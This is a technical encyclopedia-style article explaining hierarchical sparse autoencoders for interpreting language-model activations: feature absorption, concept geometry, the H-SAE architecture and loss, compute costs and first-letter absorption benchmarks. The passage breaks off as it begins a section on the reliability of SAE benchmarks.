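# Hierarchical sparse autoencoders (H-SAE): dictionaries with parent and child concepts

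## Sparse autoencoders and the problem of general and specific concepts

A hierarchical sparse autoencoder (H-SAE) breaks a language model's internal activity into concepts that people can recognise, arranged in two levels, with general ones such as "dog" above specific ones such as "corgi". Muchane, Richardson and colleagues at the University of Chicago proposed it in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025). The H-SAE modifies the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a common method in interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. An ordinary SAE keeps its concepts in a flat, unordered list. This works for unrelated concepts but causes problems when one concept includes another, as "animal" includes "elephant".

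### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long vector of numbers for each one. Every layer takes that vector as input and adds its own output to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The individual numbers in it rarely stand for anything a person could name. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has far more concepts to represent than numbers to store them in, so each concept gets its own direction in the vector space, and the directions overlap slightly. But only a few concepts apply to any one token, which gives some hope of recovering the directions from the data.

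An SAE attempts this by rewriting each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The version that matters here is the TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI set out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. For a residual-stream vector x, it computes

z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder E is a matrix with one row per feature. The SAE subtracts a learned offset b from x, then takes the dot product of the result with each row, which gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, for example, the scores (0.2, 3.1, 0.0, 1.4, 0.6) become (0, 3.1, 0, 1.4, 0). The features that keep their scores are active on that token, or "fire". The decoder D holds one direction per feature. It multiplies each kept score by its feature's direction, then adds up the results and the offset.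 In this example, the reconstruction x̂ is 3.1 times the second direction plus 1.4 times the fourth, plus b.

Training adjusts E, D and b to make the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² small, which is the whole objective in the basic TopK design. No one specifies which concepts the SAE should find. Earlier SAEs had no fixed k. Their training added an L1 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of all activations, to keep most features at zero. The penalty also shrinks activations that should be large, which Gao and colleagues wanted to avoid.

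### Why bigger dictionaries are a mixed blessing

The simplest way to improve reconstruction is to add features. Gao and colleagues found that, for a fixed k, the error falls along a smooth curve as the dictionary grows, and that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Their biggest SAE had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 activations. When they replaced the real activations with this SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's text prediction fell to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

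However, reconstruction is only a stand-in for what researchers want. Gao and colleagues point out in a footnote that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible vector its own entry, though such a dictionary would explain nothing.

Real dictionaries are nowhere near that limit, but they tend towards it as they grow. A small dictionary has room for "dog" but may not have room for every breed, so the "dog" feature activates on both corgis and greyhounds. A larger one has room for "corgi" and "greyhound", which each match their own tokens more closely than "dog" does. Muchane and colleagues describe this as a tension between reconstruction and interpretability, because accurate reconstruction requires more features, and the added features tend to be too specialised to be of much general use. Larger dictionaries are not worse in every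 respect, however. They did better on most of the quality measures that Gao and colleagues tried, including whether some single feature tracks a known concept such as the sentiment of a text.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) distinguished two things that can happen to a general concept. One is feature splitting, where a concept with one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. For example, "math" may split into "algebra" and "geometry". They found splitting in a public SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, where one feature represented tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another represented tokens starting with a capital "L". They didn't consider this much of a problem, because both features are easy to find and a user who wants "starts with L" can combine them.

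Feature absorption is worse. The general feature remains and seems to work, but it fails to fire on some tokens where it should because a more specific feature fires instead.

### How absorption arises

Suppose a model represents "animal" with a direction a and what is specific to elephants with a direction e, where a and e are orthogonal unit vectors. If we ignore everything else about the tokens, a token about an elephant has the vector a + e, and a token about another animal has the vector a.

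A person would want the dictionary to have an "animal" feature with direction a and an "elephant" feature with direction e. On an elephant token, both fire with strength 1, and their sum, a + e, is an exact reconstruction that uses two active features.

A second dictionary can instead give the "elephant" feature the direction a + e, which already includes "animal", and score "animal" by the input's dot product with a − e. Other animals still score 1, but elephants score 1 − 1 = 0, so the "animal" feature is inactive for them and the "elephant" feature alone supplies a + e. The reconstruction is just as exact, with one active feature instead of two. Any training method that rewards sparsity will therefore favor the second dictionary, in which the feature labelled "animal" represents only animals other than elephants.

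Absorption can also be partial. Suppose the "elephant" direction is e + δa, for some δ between 0 and 1, and "animal" fires on elephants at strength 1 − δ. The sum is still a + e, but the total activation falls from 2 to 2 − δ. This is soft absorption: both features fire, but the parent fires more weakly because the child's direction already includes part of it. An L1 penalty falls as δ increases, so it favors even slight absorption. TopK does not penalize the size of activations, but it allows each token only k active features. Complete absorption frees one of them to represent something else about the token, which lowers the error.

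Chanin and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data whose true features they knew. They made four features with orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four entries and an L1 penalty. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, the child, occur only when another, the parent, was present, without otherwise changing how often the child appeared. The SAE now learned a parent entry that fired except when the child was present, and a child entry whose direction was the sum of the two features' directions. It still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly, which shows that the hierarchy caused the errors.

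In the best-known example Chanin and colleagues give from a real model, one feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B appears to detect tokens that start with "S", but it doesn't fire on the token "short". A feature specific to the word "short" fires instead. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off the "short" feature made the model worse at naming the word's first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, switching it off had little effect. The "short" feature was therefore also representing that the word starts with "S", and the model was using that information.

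Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including TopK designs, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. Most of this evidence comes from first-letter spelling tests, where the correct answer for each token is beyond dispute. These tests do not directly measure concepts like "animal" and "elephant", but such pairs probably behave the same way, since the argument needs only that one concept implies the other. If so, an SAE feature meant to detect, say, deceptive behaviour could look right on every example a person inspects and still fail to activate in cases nobody thought to check.

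### A geometry for concepts within concepts

To avoid this, an SAE designer needs some idea of how a language model arranges general and specific concepts. The H-SAE takes its idea from *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024). Two of the H-SAE's four authors, Kiho Park and Victor Veitch, also worked on that paper.

Park and colleagues study the last step of a language model, which scores each token in the vocabulary as the next word using that token's "unembedding" vector. They first whiten these vectors, centring them and rescaling the space so that the vectors have equal spread in every direction. They then reason that adding a vector for "animal" to the model's state should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of mammals and birds. A vector that changed those odds would represent a blend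 of "animal" and "mammal".

Under this requirement, every animal word, such as "cat" or "dog", must have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, and every other word must have a dot product of zero. This fixes the vector's length as well as its direction, so adding and subtracting concepts is meaningful. Park and colleagues prove that the "animal" vector is perpendicular to the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors. A specific concept is therefore the general concept plus a perpendicular vector that identifies the kind. Muchane and colleagues write this as "corgi" = "dog" + "corgi given dog".

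Park and colleagues also represent a set of alternatives within a category, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, as a polytope with one corner at each concept's vector. Four concepts form a tetrahedron, which spans only three dimensions, however many dimensions the model's representation space has. Muchane and colleagues take this to mean that a concept like "dog" has two representations, a direction that indicates whether the text is about a dog and a low-dimensional subspace containing the polytope whose corners are the breeds.

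To test the theory, Park and colleagues took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy, and estimated a vector for each in Gemma 2B. They fitted each vector on 70% of the concept's words, and it also picked out the held-out words. Pushing the model's state from "plant" towards "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by about 5.1 on average. The same push changed the log-odds between mammal and reptile words by an average of −0.06, although individual word pairs varied by more than 1 in either direction.

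They inferred that the full vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" are hard for an SAE to separate because all three share a large "animal" component. A dictionary of "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" would separate cleanly.

### Does the geometry mean anything?

Some researchers doubt that these patterns reveal anything about language models. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argued this in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a December 2024 forum post that they also presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They ran the original code on nonsense categories, one of which grouped "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and found similar right angles and polytopes. They also found similar patterns after replacing the trained unembedding vectors with random ones.

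The post offers two explanations. The first is that whitening pushes the token vectors towards being at right angles to one another, and can make them exactly so if the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. Any invented hierarchy then passes the test. For example, given six tokens, a to f, we could call a, b and c "bleggs" and a alone a "lant". If the "blegg" vector is the average of its three token vectors, it is at right angles to "lant minus blegg", although both words are meaningless. (The post uses the sum of the three, for which this relation fails. The average has the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires.) Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions and about 256,000 tokens, so its token vectors cannot all be at exact right angles, but random vectors in that many dimensions come close, with the cosine of the angle between two of them typically around 0.02. The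 second explanation is that a random point in 2,048 dimensions almost never falls inside the shape spanned by a handful of others, so nearly any set of categories will appear to form a polytope.

Responding to an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Park conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. A revised paper added them. In one control, each concept is paired with a randomly chosen parent, and the right angles disappear, as expected. If parent and child were two unrelated vectors at right angles, the difference "child minus parent" would point away from the parent. The difference can be at right angles to the parent only if the child's vector contains the parent's in full, and high dimensionality alone does not cause that.

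The critics had a point, though, because overlapping word lists can produce right angles by themselves. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the tokens, so that "mammal" became a random set of words inside a larger random set called "animal", the right angles remained. To remove the effect, they estimated each concept from its own independent 70% sample of words, so that the child's list no longer sat wholly inside the parent's. The real vectors kept their right angles, while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine of about −0.2, roughly nine times the typical chance value in magnitude. This second comparison is the convincing one. In the comments, the critic who wrote the earlier post acknowledged that the new shuffling controls were much better, but still worried about what the geometry implies for steering a model's behaviour. Park's reply was weaker on the polytopes, defending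 them mainly as a consequence of the definitions and noting that in practice tokens scatter around the corners.

More recently, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) supports the geometry and offers a simpler explanation for it. Words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. Nava and Wyart prove that in an idealised tree this alone makes the main axes of variation split concepts from coarse to fine, with plants separated from animals first, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the pattern in word2vec, a much simpler method for turning words into vectors, and in Gemma 2B. In both, it was well above shuffled baselines and appeared with or without whitening. A model built purely from co-occurrence also reproduced Park and colleagues' near-right angles, though not exact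 right angles. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry is real but need not reflect any special mechanism for hierarchy. This probably matters little for SAE design, since a dictionary has to fit the shape of the vectors whatever produced it.

Park and colleagues studied only the final layer and wrote that their technique does not work elsewhere, but Muchane and colleagues trained the H-SAE on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, so it is unclear whether the theory applies there. The nearest evidence about inner layers comes from *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026), which studied four Llama and Qwen models. Sakata and colleagues learned linear maps between a child such as "Osaka" and its parent "Japan", and tested whether the maps could identify the right parent for places, people and organisms in parts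 of the hierarchy held out from training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps did so for between 52% and 93% of test items, depending on the subject area. The information was in subspaces of roughly 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand. This is encouraging for a design that gives each general concept a small subspace, but Sakata and colleagues measured one subspace for a whole subject area and level of the hierarchy, and did not test whether child concepts such as breeds of dog form the corners of a geometric shape.

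## How the H-SAE attaches child features to parent features

The H-SAE is an ordinary TopK SAE in which every feature has a tiny SAE of its own. The features of the main SAE are the parents, and the features in a parent's tiny SAE are its children. Muchane and colleagues call them "experts" and "sublatents". "Expert" comes from mixture-of-experts models, neural networks divided into many specialised parts, only a few of which run on any one input. The H-SAE likewise runs a parent's tiny SAE only when the parent is active.

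The H-SAE's design copies the geometry in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for the breed. The parent feature supplies the "dog" vector, and the child feature supplies the breed vector.

### From an input to its reconstruction

For a residual-stream vector x, the H-SAE computes

x̂ = Σ [ zⱼdⱼ + Upⱼ SAEⱼ(Downⱼ x) ]

where the sum runs over the k active parents. As in a flat SAE, zⱼ is the activation of parent j and dⱼ is its direction. Downⱼ and Upⱼ are matrices that belong to that parent alone. Downⱼ reduces the long vector x to a list of s numbers, and Upⱼ turns a list of s numbers back into a full-length vector. SAEⱼ is the tiny SAE that works in the small space between them.

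Suppose a miniature H-SAE with k = 2, s = 2 and three children per parent processes the token "corgi". The top-level encoder computes a score for every parent. LeakyReLU leaves positive scores unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero, and TopK then keeps the two largest scores. In this example, these are 0.6 for "dog" and 0.2 for "Wales". The "dog" parent contributes 0.6 times its direction.

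The "dog" parent's Down matrix then reduces x to two numbers, say (0.3, 0.1). In this small space the three breeds sit at the corners of a triangle, with corgi at (1, 0), greyhound at (−0.5, 0.87) and poodle at (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of (0.3, 0.1) with each corner gives scores of 0.3 for corgi, about −0.06 for greyhound and about −0.24 for poodle. The tiny SAE keeps only the largest score, so its output is 0.3 × (1, 0) = (0.3, 0). The Up matrix turns this into a full-length vector, which the H-SAE adds to the "dog" contribution. The "Wales" parent goes through the same steps with its own matrices and children, and the sum of all four contributions is x̂.

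A greyhound token would activate the same parent but a different child. A token that mentions a dog without naming a breed might give (0.01, −0.02) in the small space, and "poodle" would then have the highest score, about 0.01. The H-SAE always selects a child, so it can only represent a dog of no particular breed by giving that child a strength close to zero.

In the main experiments k is 32, so one token can use 64 dictionary entries (32 parents and 32 children), while a flat SAE with the same k uses 32. The small space has four dimensions when each parent has 16 children and eight when it has 64. Muchane and colleagues scale each input to length 1 but leave out the offset b of the flat design because they found that it made training less stable.

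The paper's pseudocode omits the step that keeps only one child per active parent. As written, it would let all 16 children contribute, so the second level would no longer be sparse. The omission is probably a mistake, because the equation and the surrounding text both specify a single child, as does the theory behind the design, which places a specific concept at one corner of a polytope.

### What the structure guarantees and what it fixes in advance

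A child can fire only if its parent is among the k active features, which rules out complete absorption within a family. In the earlier example, a flat SAE used one fewer active feature by having "elephant" also represent "animal". An H-SAE cannot do this if "elephant" is a child of "animal", because switching off the parent also switches off the child.

However, the guarantee doesn't stop the SAE from learning "corgi" as a second parent next to "dog". The two would then compete for the k places, and "corgi" could absorb "dog" as in a flat dictionary. A child can also partly absorb its own parent, because the formula doesn't multiply the child's contribution by the parent's activation. A parent that barely makes the top 32 can therefore have a strong child whose direction includes part of the parent's concept.

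The geometric theory would rule this out by making the breed vector perpendicular to the "dog" vector, but the H-SAE does not enforce that. Down and Up are two trainable matrices, and the tiny SAE receives a reduced copy of x itself, including whatever "dog" content Down preserves. The number of dimensions also differs from the theory. Four alternatives form a tetrahedron in three dimensions, so 16 alternatives should span 15, but the H-SAE gives them four. Sixteen points can all be corners of a four-dimensional shape, such as a four-dimensional cube, but they can't vary independently of one another as the theory requires.

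Several other choices are built in before training starts:

- There are only two levels. "Dog" can be a parent of "corgi" or a child of "animal", but one feature cannot be both.
- Each child has one parent. If "python" belongs under both "snake" and "programming language", the H-SAE has to learn it twice or leave it out of one family.
- Every parent has the same number of children, although there are seven days of the week and almost 200 countries.
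- An active parent selects exactly one child, which suits breeds of dog better than properties that can occur together, such as "large" and "brown".

In the H-SAE, each child's parent is fixed, and training determines only what the child means. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) instead reassigns features to their most similar parents every 5,000 training steps and leaves the worst-matching 20% without a parent. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), like the H-SAE, lets a child fire only when its parent does, but it allows more than two levels and moves unused children to other parents during training. Cao, Nhat and colleagues argue that a fixed tree can leave children stuck under parents that never fire. The H-SAE also has this risk, because if a parent never fires, none of its 16 children can fire either.

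### The training objective

The H-SAE's loss adds three terms to the reconstruction error:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1 ‖x − x̂ₕᵢ₉ₕ‖² + 0.1 Lₒᵣₜₕₒ + 0.001 Lₛₚₐᵣₛₑ

The first term is the squared error of the full reconstruction. In the second, x̂ₕᵢ₉ₕ is the reconstruction from the parents alone, without any children. Muchane and colleagues added it so that the parents would mean something in their own right and not merely decide which tiny SAEs to run. They gave it a low weight because the parents have less capacity than the whole H-SAE. (Matryoshka SAEs, which have no explicit parents, also require part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input alone.)

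This second term is important despite its small weight. A parent and its child fire together, so the full reconstruction is the same whichever of them carries the "dog" part of a corgi. Without the second term, the parent could shrink to almost nothing while the child's direction took over its content. The second term penalizes this because the reconstruction from the parents alone gets worse as the parent shrinks.

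The fourth term, an L1 penalty on activations, instead favours soft absorption. In the earlier elephant example, where the "animal" parent fires at strength 1 − δ and the child's direction is e + δa, the parents-only term is 0.1(1 + δ²) and the L1 term is 0.001(2 − δ). Their sum is smallest at δ = 0.005, so the child should absorb only about half a percent of the parent. Real activations are much messier, but the calculation suggests that the parents-only term is the main reason general content stays in the parent.

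That calculation assumes the L1 term penalises the activations that the H-SAE actually uses. The pseudocode defines it this way, summing the sizes of the selected parents' activations and those of their children. The main text instead describes a penalty on features outside the top k, which would not affect the active ones. The appendix supports the pseudocode's version. Muchane and colleagues explain there that very weak activations often mean little, and that the penalty lets the H-SAE use fewer than k features when the rest add nothing useful, which a penalty on unselected features would not do.

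The remaining term is the bi-orthogonality penalty, which discourages redundant parents, such as several features for "dog". It is

Lₒᵣₜₕₒ = ‖ED − diag(ED)‖_F / (m² − m)

where m is the number of parents. The entry in row i and column j of ED is the dot product of parent i's encoder row with parent j's decoder direction. Subtracting the diagonal leaves only the entries for pairs of different parents, and the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of their squares. If all these entries were zero, feeding the parents' reconstruction back into the encoder would give each parent a score that depended only on its own earlier activation. With 16,384 parents in 2,304 dimensions they cannot all be zero, because ED has a rank of at most 2,304, so the penalty can only make them small.

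The pseudocode has DE in place of ED. DE has one row and column per dimension of the residual stream, so its entries don't compare pairs of features. The version in the text must be the intended one, because the denominator m² − m is the number of off-diagonal entries in ED.

The formula gives a very small penalty. If the encoder and decoder vectors have length 1 and point in random directions, a typical off-diagonal entry is about 0.02, and the weighted penalty for 16,384 parents is roughly 0.0000001. A reconstruction that missed only 1% of an input's squared length would have an error of 0.01, tens of thousands of times larger. Muchane and colleagues nevertheless report that the term was very effective at preventing dead features, which are features that almost never fire. The code may scale the penalty differently from the printed formula.

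Muchane and colleagues used the penalty in place of the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, which trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. With either method, well under 1% of features failed to fire in a million tokens. They had originally added the penalty to get features that combine cleanly, but had no way to measure whether it helped with that.

### Which parts are necessary?

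Muchane and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a method. They used Gemma 2 2B's unembedding matrix, which makes a small, convenient dataset, rather than the residual stream. They discarded rare and meaningless tokens, leaving 186,032 of the 256,128. The H-SAE had 2,048 parents with 32 children each, and k was 5. They trained versions without the orthogonality penalty, without the L1 penalty, and without either.

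They then judged by eye the features that fired on words such as "Queen", "Chicago" and "python". Neither penalty seemed necessary for interpretable features or hierarchy. In the main experiments, they kept the orthogonality term because it reduced dead features, and kept the L1 term for the flexibility described above.

This is weak evidence, since there are no scores and Muchane and colleagues chose the example words to show a variety of features. The penalty weights, 0.025 for orthogonality and 0.0025 for L1, also differed from those in the main experiments. But the examples support the conclusion that the penalties are optional, and for "python" the version without the orthogonality penalty arguably looks better. Its two strongest parents represented "py" and programming languages such as Java. In the full version, the strongest parent represented the word "pit" and had a child for "Python".

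The "pit" example also shows that a child doesn't have to be a kind of its parent. The architecture makes the two fire together, and any semantic relationship between them has to come from training.

The children were often nearly inactive. On "Queen", the full version activated parents for "king", "lady", "qu", job titles such as "Officer", and "chairman". The parents' strengths ranged from about 0.06 to 0.53, while all five selected children had strengths below 0.001. One child's strength was slightly negative, which is possible because LeakyReLU shrinks negative scores without removing them. On "Chicago", a parent for US states had an active child for Midwestern states. Muchane and colleagues read this as the intended behaviour, with children firing strongly only when the specific concept is relevant. That reading is reasonable, although "Queen" is a fairly specific word and the parents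 evidently represented it with almost no contribution from the children.

Whitening the vectors first, as Park and colleagues had done, made a much bigger difference. Without it, the features were meaningless. For example, one parent whose top words included the Italian for January, June, September and December was among the five strongest for both "Chicago" and "python".

Whitening changes how the loss weights errors in different directions. If C is the covariance matrix of the vectors, the squared error after whitening equals (x − x̂)ᵀC⁻¹(x − x̂) in the original space. Errors along directions in which the vectors vary little therefore count for more, so an SAE can't achieve a low loss by reconstructing only the few directions with the most variation.

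For the residual-stream experiments, however, the only rescaling that Muchane and colleagues describe is to length 1. They suggest a different measure of reconstruction error as promising future work. The H-SAE apparently found recognisable concepts at layer 20 without whitening, so the unembedding result may not carry over to inner layers. The finding that the two penalties are unnecessary may not carry over either.

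### What the second level costs

Muchane and colleagues give a formula for how the compute needed for a forward pass grows with each setting. Their sizes for Gemma 2 2B are 16,384 parents with 16 children each, a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, k = 32 and s = 4.

The top-level encoder scores every parent, which takes 16,384 × 2,304, or about 37.7 million, multiplications per token. The second level runs for only 32 parents. For each parent, the Down and Up matrices each take 4 × 2,304 = 9,216 multiplications, and the tiny SAE takes at most 128. All 32 parents together add about 0.6 million multiplications, or 1.6%.

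The H-SAE must store the matrices of every parent, active or not. The top level has 75.5 million parameters, split equally between the encoder and decoder. Each tiny SAE with its two matrices adds 18,560 parameters, or 304 million across all the parents. The total is about 380 million parameters, five times as many as in the flat SAE.

| Design | Dictionary entries | Multiplications per token | Stored parameters |
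|---|---|---|---|
| Flat SAE | 16,384 | 37.8 million | 75 million |
| H-SAE, 16 children per parent | 278,528 | 38.4 million | 380 million |
| H-SAE, 64 children per parent | 1,064,960 | 39.0 million | 696 million |
| Flat SAE with as many entries as the 16-child H-SAE | 278,528 | 642 million | 1,283 million |

The last row shows that a flat SAE with the same number of entries would need about 17 times as many multiplications and over three times as many parameters. But its entries would be more flexible, since each could point in any direction in the 2,304-dimensional space and fire on any token.

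Muchane and colleagues note that the saving extends to training, because each token uses only a small part of the H-SAE. Every parameter must still be in memory, along with the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for it. At four bytes per number, that is about 4.6 gigabytes for the H-SAE and 0.9 for the flat SAE, which is manageable on current hardware. The H-SAE trained slightly faster than the flat baseline, mainly because the baseline's auxiliary loss was slow in their simple implementation. They did not analyse compute in detail.

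Before the H-SAE, *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) ran only part of an SAE on each input, purely to save compute. In a flat TopK SAE, the encoder is the bottleneck because it must score the whole dictionary, while the decoder uses only k entries. A Switch SAE divides the dictionary among several smaller SAEs, called experts, and a router sends each input to one of them. With 16,384 features split evenly among 16 experts, for example, the router and the chosen expert's encoder together need about 2.4 million multiplications instead of 37.7 million.

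The H-SAE doesn't reduce compute in this way, because it still scores all its parents. But its routing decision is meaningful, because the score that switches on the tiny SAE is also the activation of the "dog" feature and contributes to the reconstruction. A Switch SAE's router only chooses an expert, and the features inside that expert may have nothing in common. Mudide and colleagues found no clear clustering of features by expert, and some features appeared in more than one expert. These duplicates are expected, because a concept that occurs in inputs sent to different experts has to be available in each of them.

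*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) attributes this duplication to experts that specialise too little, and proposes sending each input to two or more experts whose features compete for the same k places. The H-SAE instead reduces the need for copies by making all the parents available to every token. Its child features can still be duplicated, because a concept learned under one parent is unavailable when only another parent is active.

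## What the original experiments measured and found

Muchane and colleagues tested the H-SAE on a language model's internal activations. They conclude that it reconstructs those activations better than a flat SAE, that its features are at least as interpretable, and that it learns a hierarchy. Their evidence is much stronger for reconstruction than for hierarchy.

Muchane and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia and saved 1 billion residual-stream vectors from layer 20, using only the first 256 tokens of each article. About half the vectors came from English articles and the rest from the 128 largest Wikipedias in other languages. They trained every SAE on four complete passes through these vectors. The openings of encyclopedia articles contain many names of people, places and categories, so a hierarchy of concepts may be easier to learn from them than from code or conversation.

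The baseline was a flat TopK SAE trained on the same data. Its reconstruction error was about the same as that of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, so the baseline was not unusually weak.

### Reconstruction

Muchane and colleagues measured reconstruction quality in two ways. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The cross-entropy score measures how well Gemma still predicts text when the reconstructions replace its real activations. A score of 1 means Gemma predicts text as well as it does with its real activations, and 0 means it predicts no better than when the activations are set to zero.

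The H-SAE did better than the flat SAE on both measures across the dictionary sizes tested, with either 16 or 64 children per parent. The paper calls the improvement dramatic. Its most specific claim is that an H-SAE with 64 children per parent is on par with a flat SAE with "32 top-level features" at a quarter of the compute. The 32 must mean 32k (32,768), because a flat SAE with 32 features and k = 32 would use its whole dictionary on every token. The H-SAE in this comparison presumably had 8,192 parents, since the parents account for nearly all of the compute.

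On that reading, the two SAEs compare as follows:

| | H-SAE | Flat SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Parents or features | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| Children per parent | 64 | none |
| Multiplications per token | 20 million | 76 million |
| Stored parameters | 348 million | 151 million |
| Entries active per token | up to 64 | 32 |

The H-SAE saves compute but needs 2.3 times as many parameters as a flat SAE to reach the same quality, so the flat SAE would be the better choice when memory is limited.

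The difference in active entries is a bigger problem for the comparison. Any SAE reconstructs better when it can use more features at once, and the H-SAE can add a child to each of its 32 parents. A child adds less flexibility than a feature chosen freely from the whole dictionary, because picking one of a parent's 16 children takes only 4 bits of information, while picking one of 16,384 features takes 14. But each child has its own strength, which gives the H-SAE 32 more numbers to adjust for every token.

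Muchane and colleagues trained all their models with k = 32, so they had no flat SAE with k = 64 to show how much of the improvement comes from these extra numbers. They also don't report how many children fire with more than negligible strength, so the effective number of active entries could be well below 64. The results show that adding children improves reconstruction with little extra computation, but not that the children help because they match a hierarchy in the data.

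### The first-letter test

Better reconstruction would be worth little if the features became harder to understand. Muchane and colleagues therefore checked for feature absorption with the first-letter test from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE benchmarks. The test works as follows:

1. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise a token's first letter from the language model's activations. The probe's weights give a direction for, say, "starts with S".
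2. Find the SAE feature that best identifies the letter. Add further features only if they clearly help, in case the letter's feature has split.
3. On tokens that start with the letter, check whether these main features supply the "starts with S" direction or whether other features supply it instead.

If the main feature contributes 3 units along the probe's direction on the token "short" and a feature for the word "short" contributes 1, a quarter of the letter information comes from the word feature instead of the main one. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, distinguishes the average of these fractions from the rate of full absorption, which counts only extreme cases. Muchane and colleagues describe something like the average fraction in their text, but their figure caption seems closer to a count of affected tokens.

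Chanin and colleagues originally detected absorption by switching features off and observing how the model's answers changed. SAEBench instead measures each feature's contribution to the probe directly. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), this makes the test more consistent across layers. That matters for a late layer such as layer 20, where the model may already have moved the spelling information elsewhere.

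The H-SAE showed less absorption than the flat SAE, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary widened. Muchane and colleagues do not say whether the test included child features. They conclude that hierarchy "moderately improves interpretability of the top-level features", which suggests they were mainly thinking of the parents. If the test covered only parents, it would miss any letter information that a child had absorbed from its own parent.

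The extra active entries could also explain part of the result. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured absorption in 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features absorbed 22% to 32% of tokens when 20 to 40 features were active, but no TopK SAE with 160 or more active features exceeded 2.4%. An H-SAE with up to 64 active entries might therefore absorb less than a flat SAE with 32 active features, even if its children were unrelated to their parents.

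### Are the absorbing features children?

The H-SAE is meant to prevent absorption by making a child feature depend on its parent. This helps only if the absorbing features are the kind that would become children. Zhang and colleagues found that most absorbing features in the first-letter test are not of that kind.

The experiments identified 7,067 absorbing features and tested whether each lay "below" the letter's main feature, meaning that the main feature also fired on at least 70% of the absorbing feature's tokens. None met this threshold. This partly follows from the definition, because an absorbing feature fires on tokens where the main feature does not fire. Even a perfect child concept, such as an "elephant" feature that had completely absorbed "animal", would fail this test.

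About half of the tokens that activated the absorbing features didn't start with the letter. In one SAE, the main feature for "s" missed 682 test tokens, and a single other feature absorbed 306 of them. That feature detected the letters "st" anywhere in a token, so it also fired on "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens started with "s". The concepts "starts with s" and "contains st" overlap, but neither is a subset of the other.

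Most absorbing features represented words or word stems, often together with their translations. One fired on "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor". In an H-SAE, a child never fires without its parent, so making this feature a child of "starts with L" would stop it from firing on "aime" and "amor". The H-SAE's guarantee therefore has little relevance to most first-letter absorption.

The H-SAE could also reduce absorption by moving specific features to the second level, where they don't compete with general ones for the k places. In TopK SAEs with k = 20, Zhang and colleagues found that the letter feature usually had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but other features outranked it, so freeing some places could help. In SAEs with k of 80 or more, however, the missing letter feature typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th, far too low for a few free places to make a difference.

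Zhang and colleagues found similar problems when they tested meaning, which is arguably more relevant than spelling to a method designed for concepts like "dog" and "corgi". They compared lists of related words, such as weekdays, with the broader groups that contain them, such as words about time. For each list and group, they took the narrowest feature that fired on at least 70% of its tokens. In 60% of cases, neither feature's tokens fell mostly within the other's, compared with 13% for random subsets of the same groups. The features of flat SAEs evidently don't match human hierarchies very closely. Zhang and colleagues suggest SAEs with a lattice or graph structure, in which a feature can have several parents instead of the single parent the H-SAE allows.

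The word "absorption" also covers more than one problem. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two. In the first, which the first-letter test measures, a feature fails to fire on some members of its concept. In the second, a dictionary represents a whole family of concepts by one shared direction and has no separate entries for the children. A low score on the first-letter test doesn't rule out the second problem. An H-SAE always has entries for children, but they may not capture meaningful distinctions.

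### How reliable are the benchmarks?

David Chanin, who led the original work on absorption, audited six of SAEBench's measures of general SAE quality in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin repeated each measurement on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked scores during training and, where possible, compared the scores with the right answer on artificial data.

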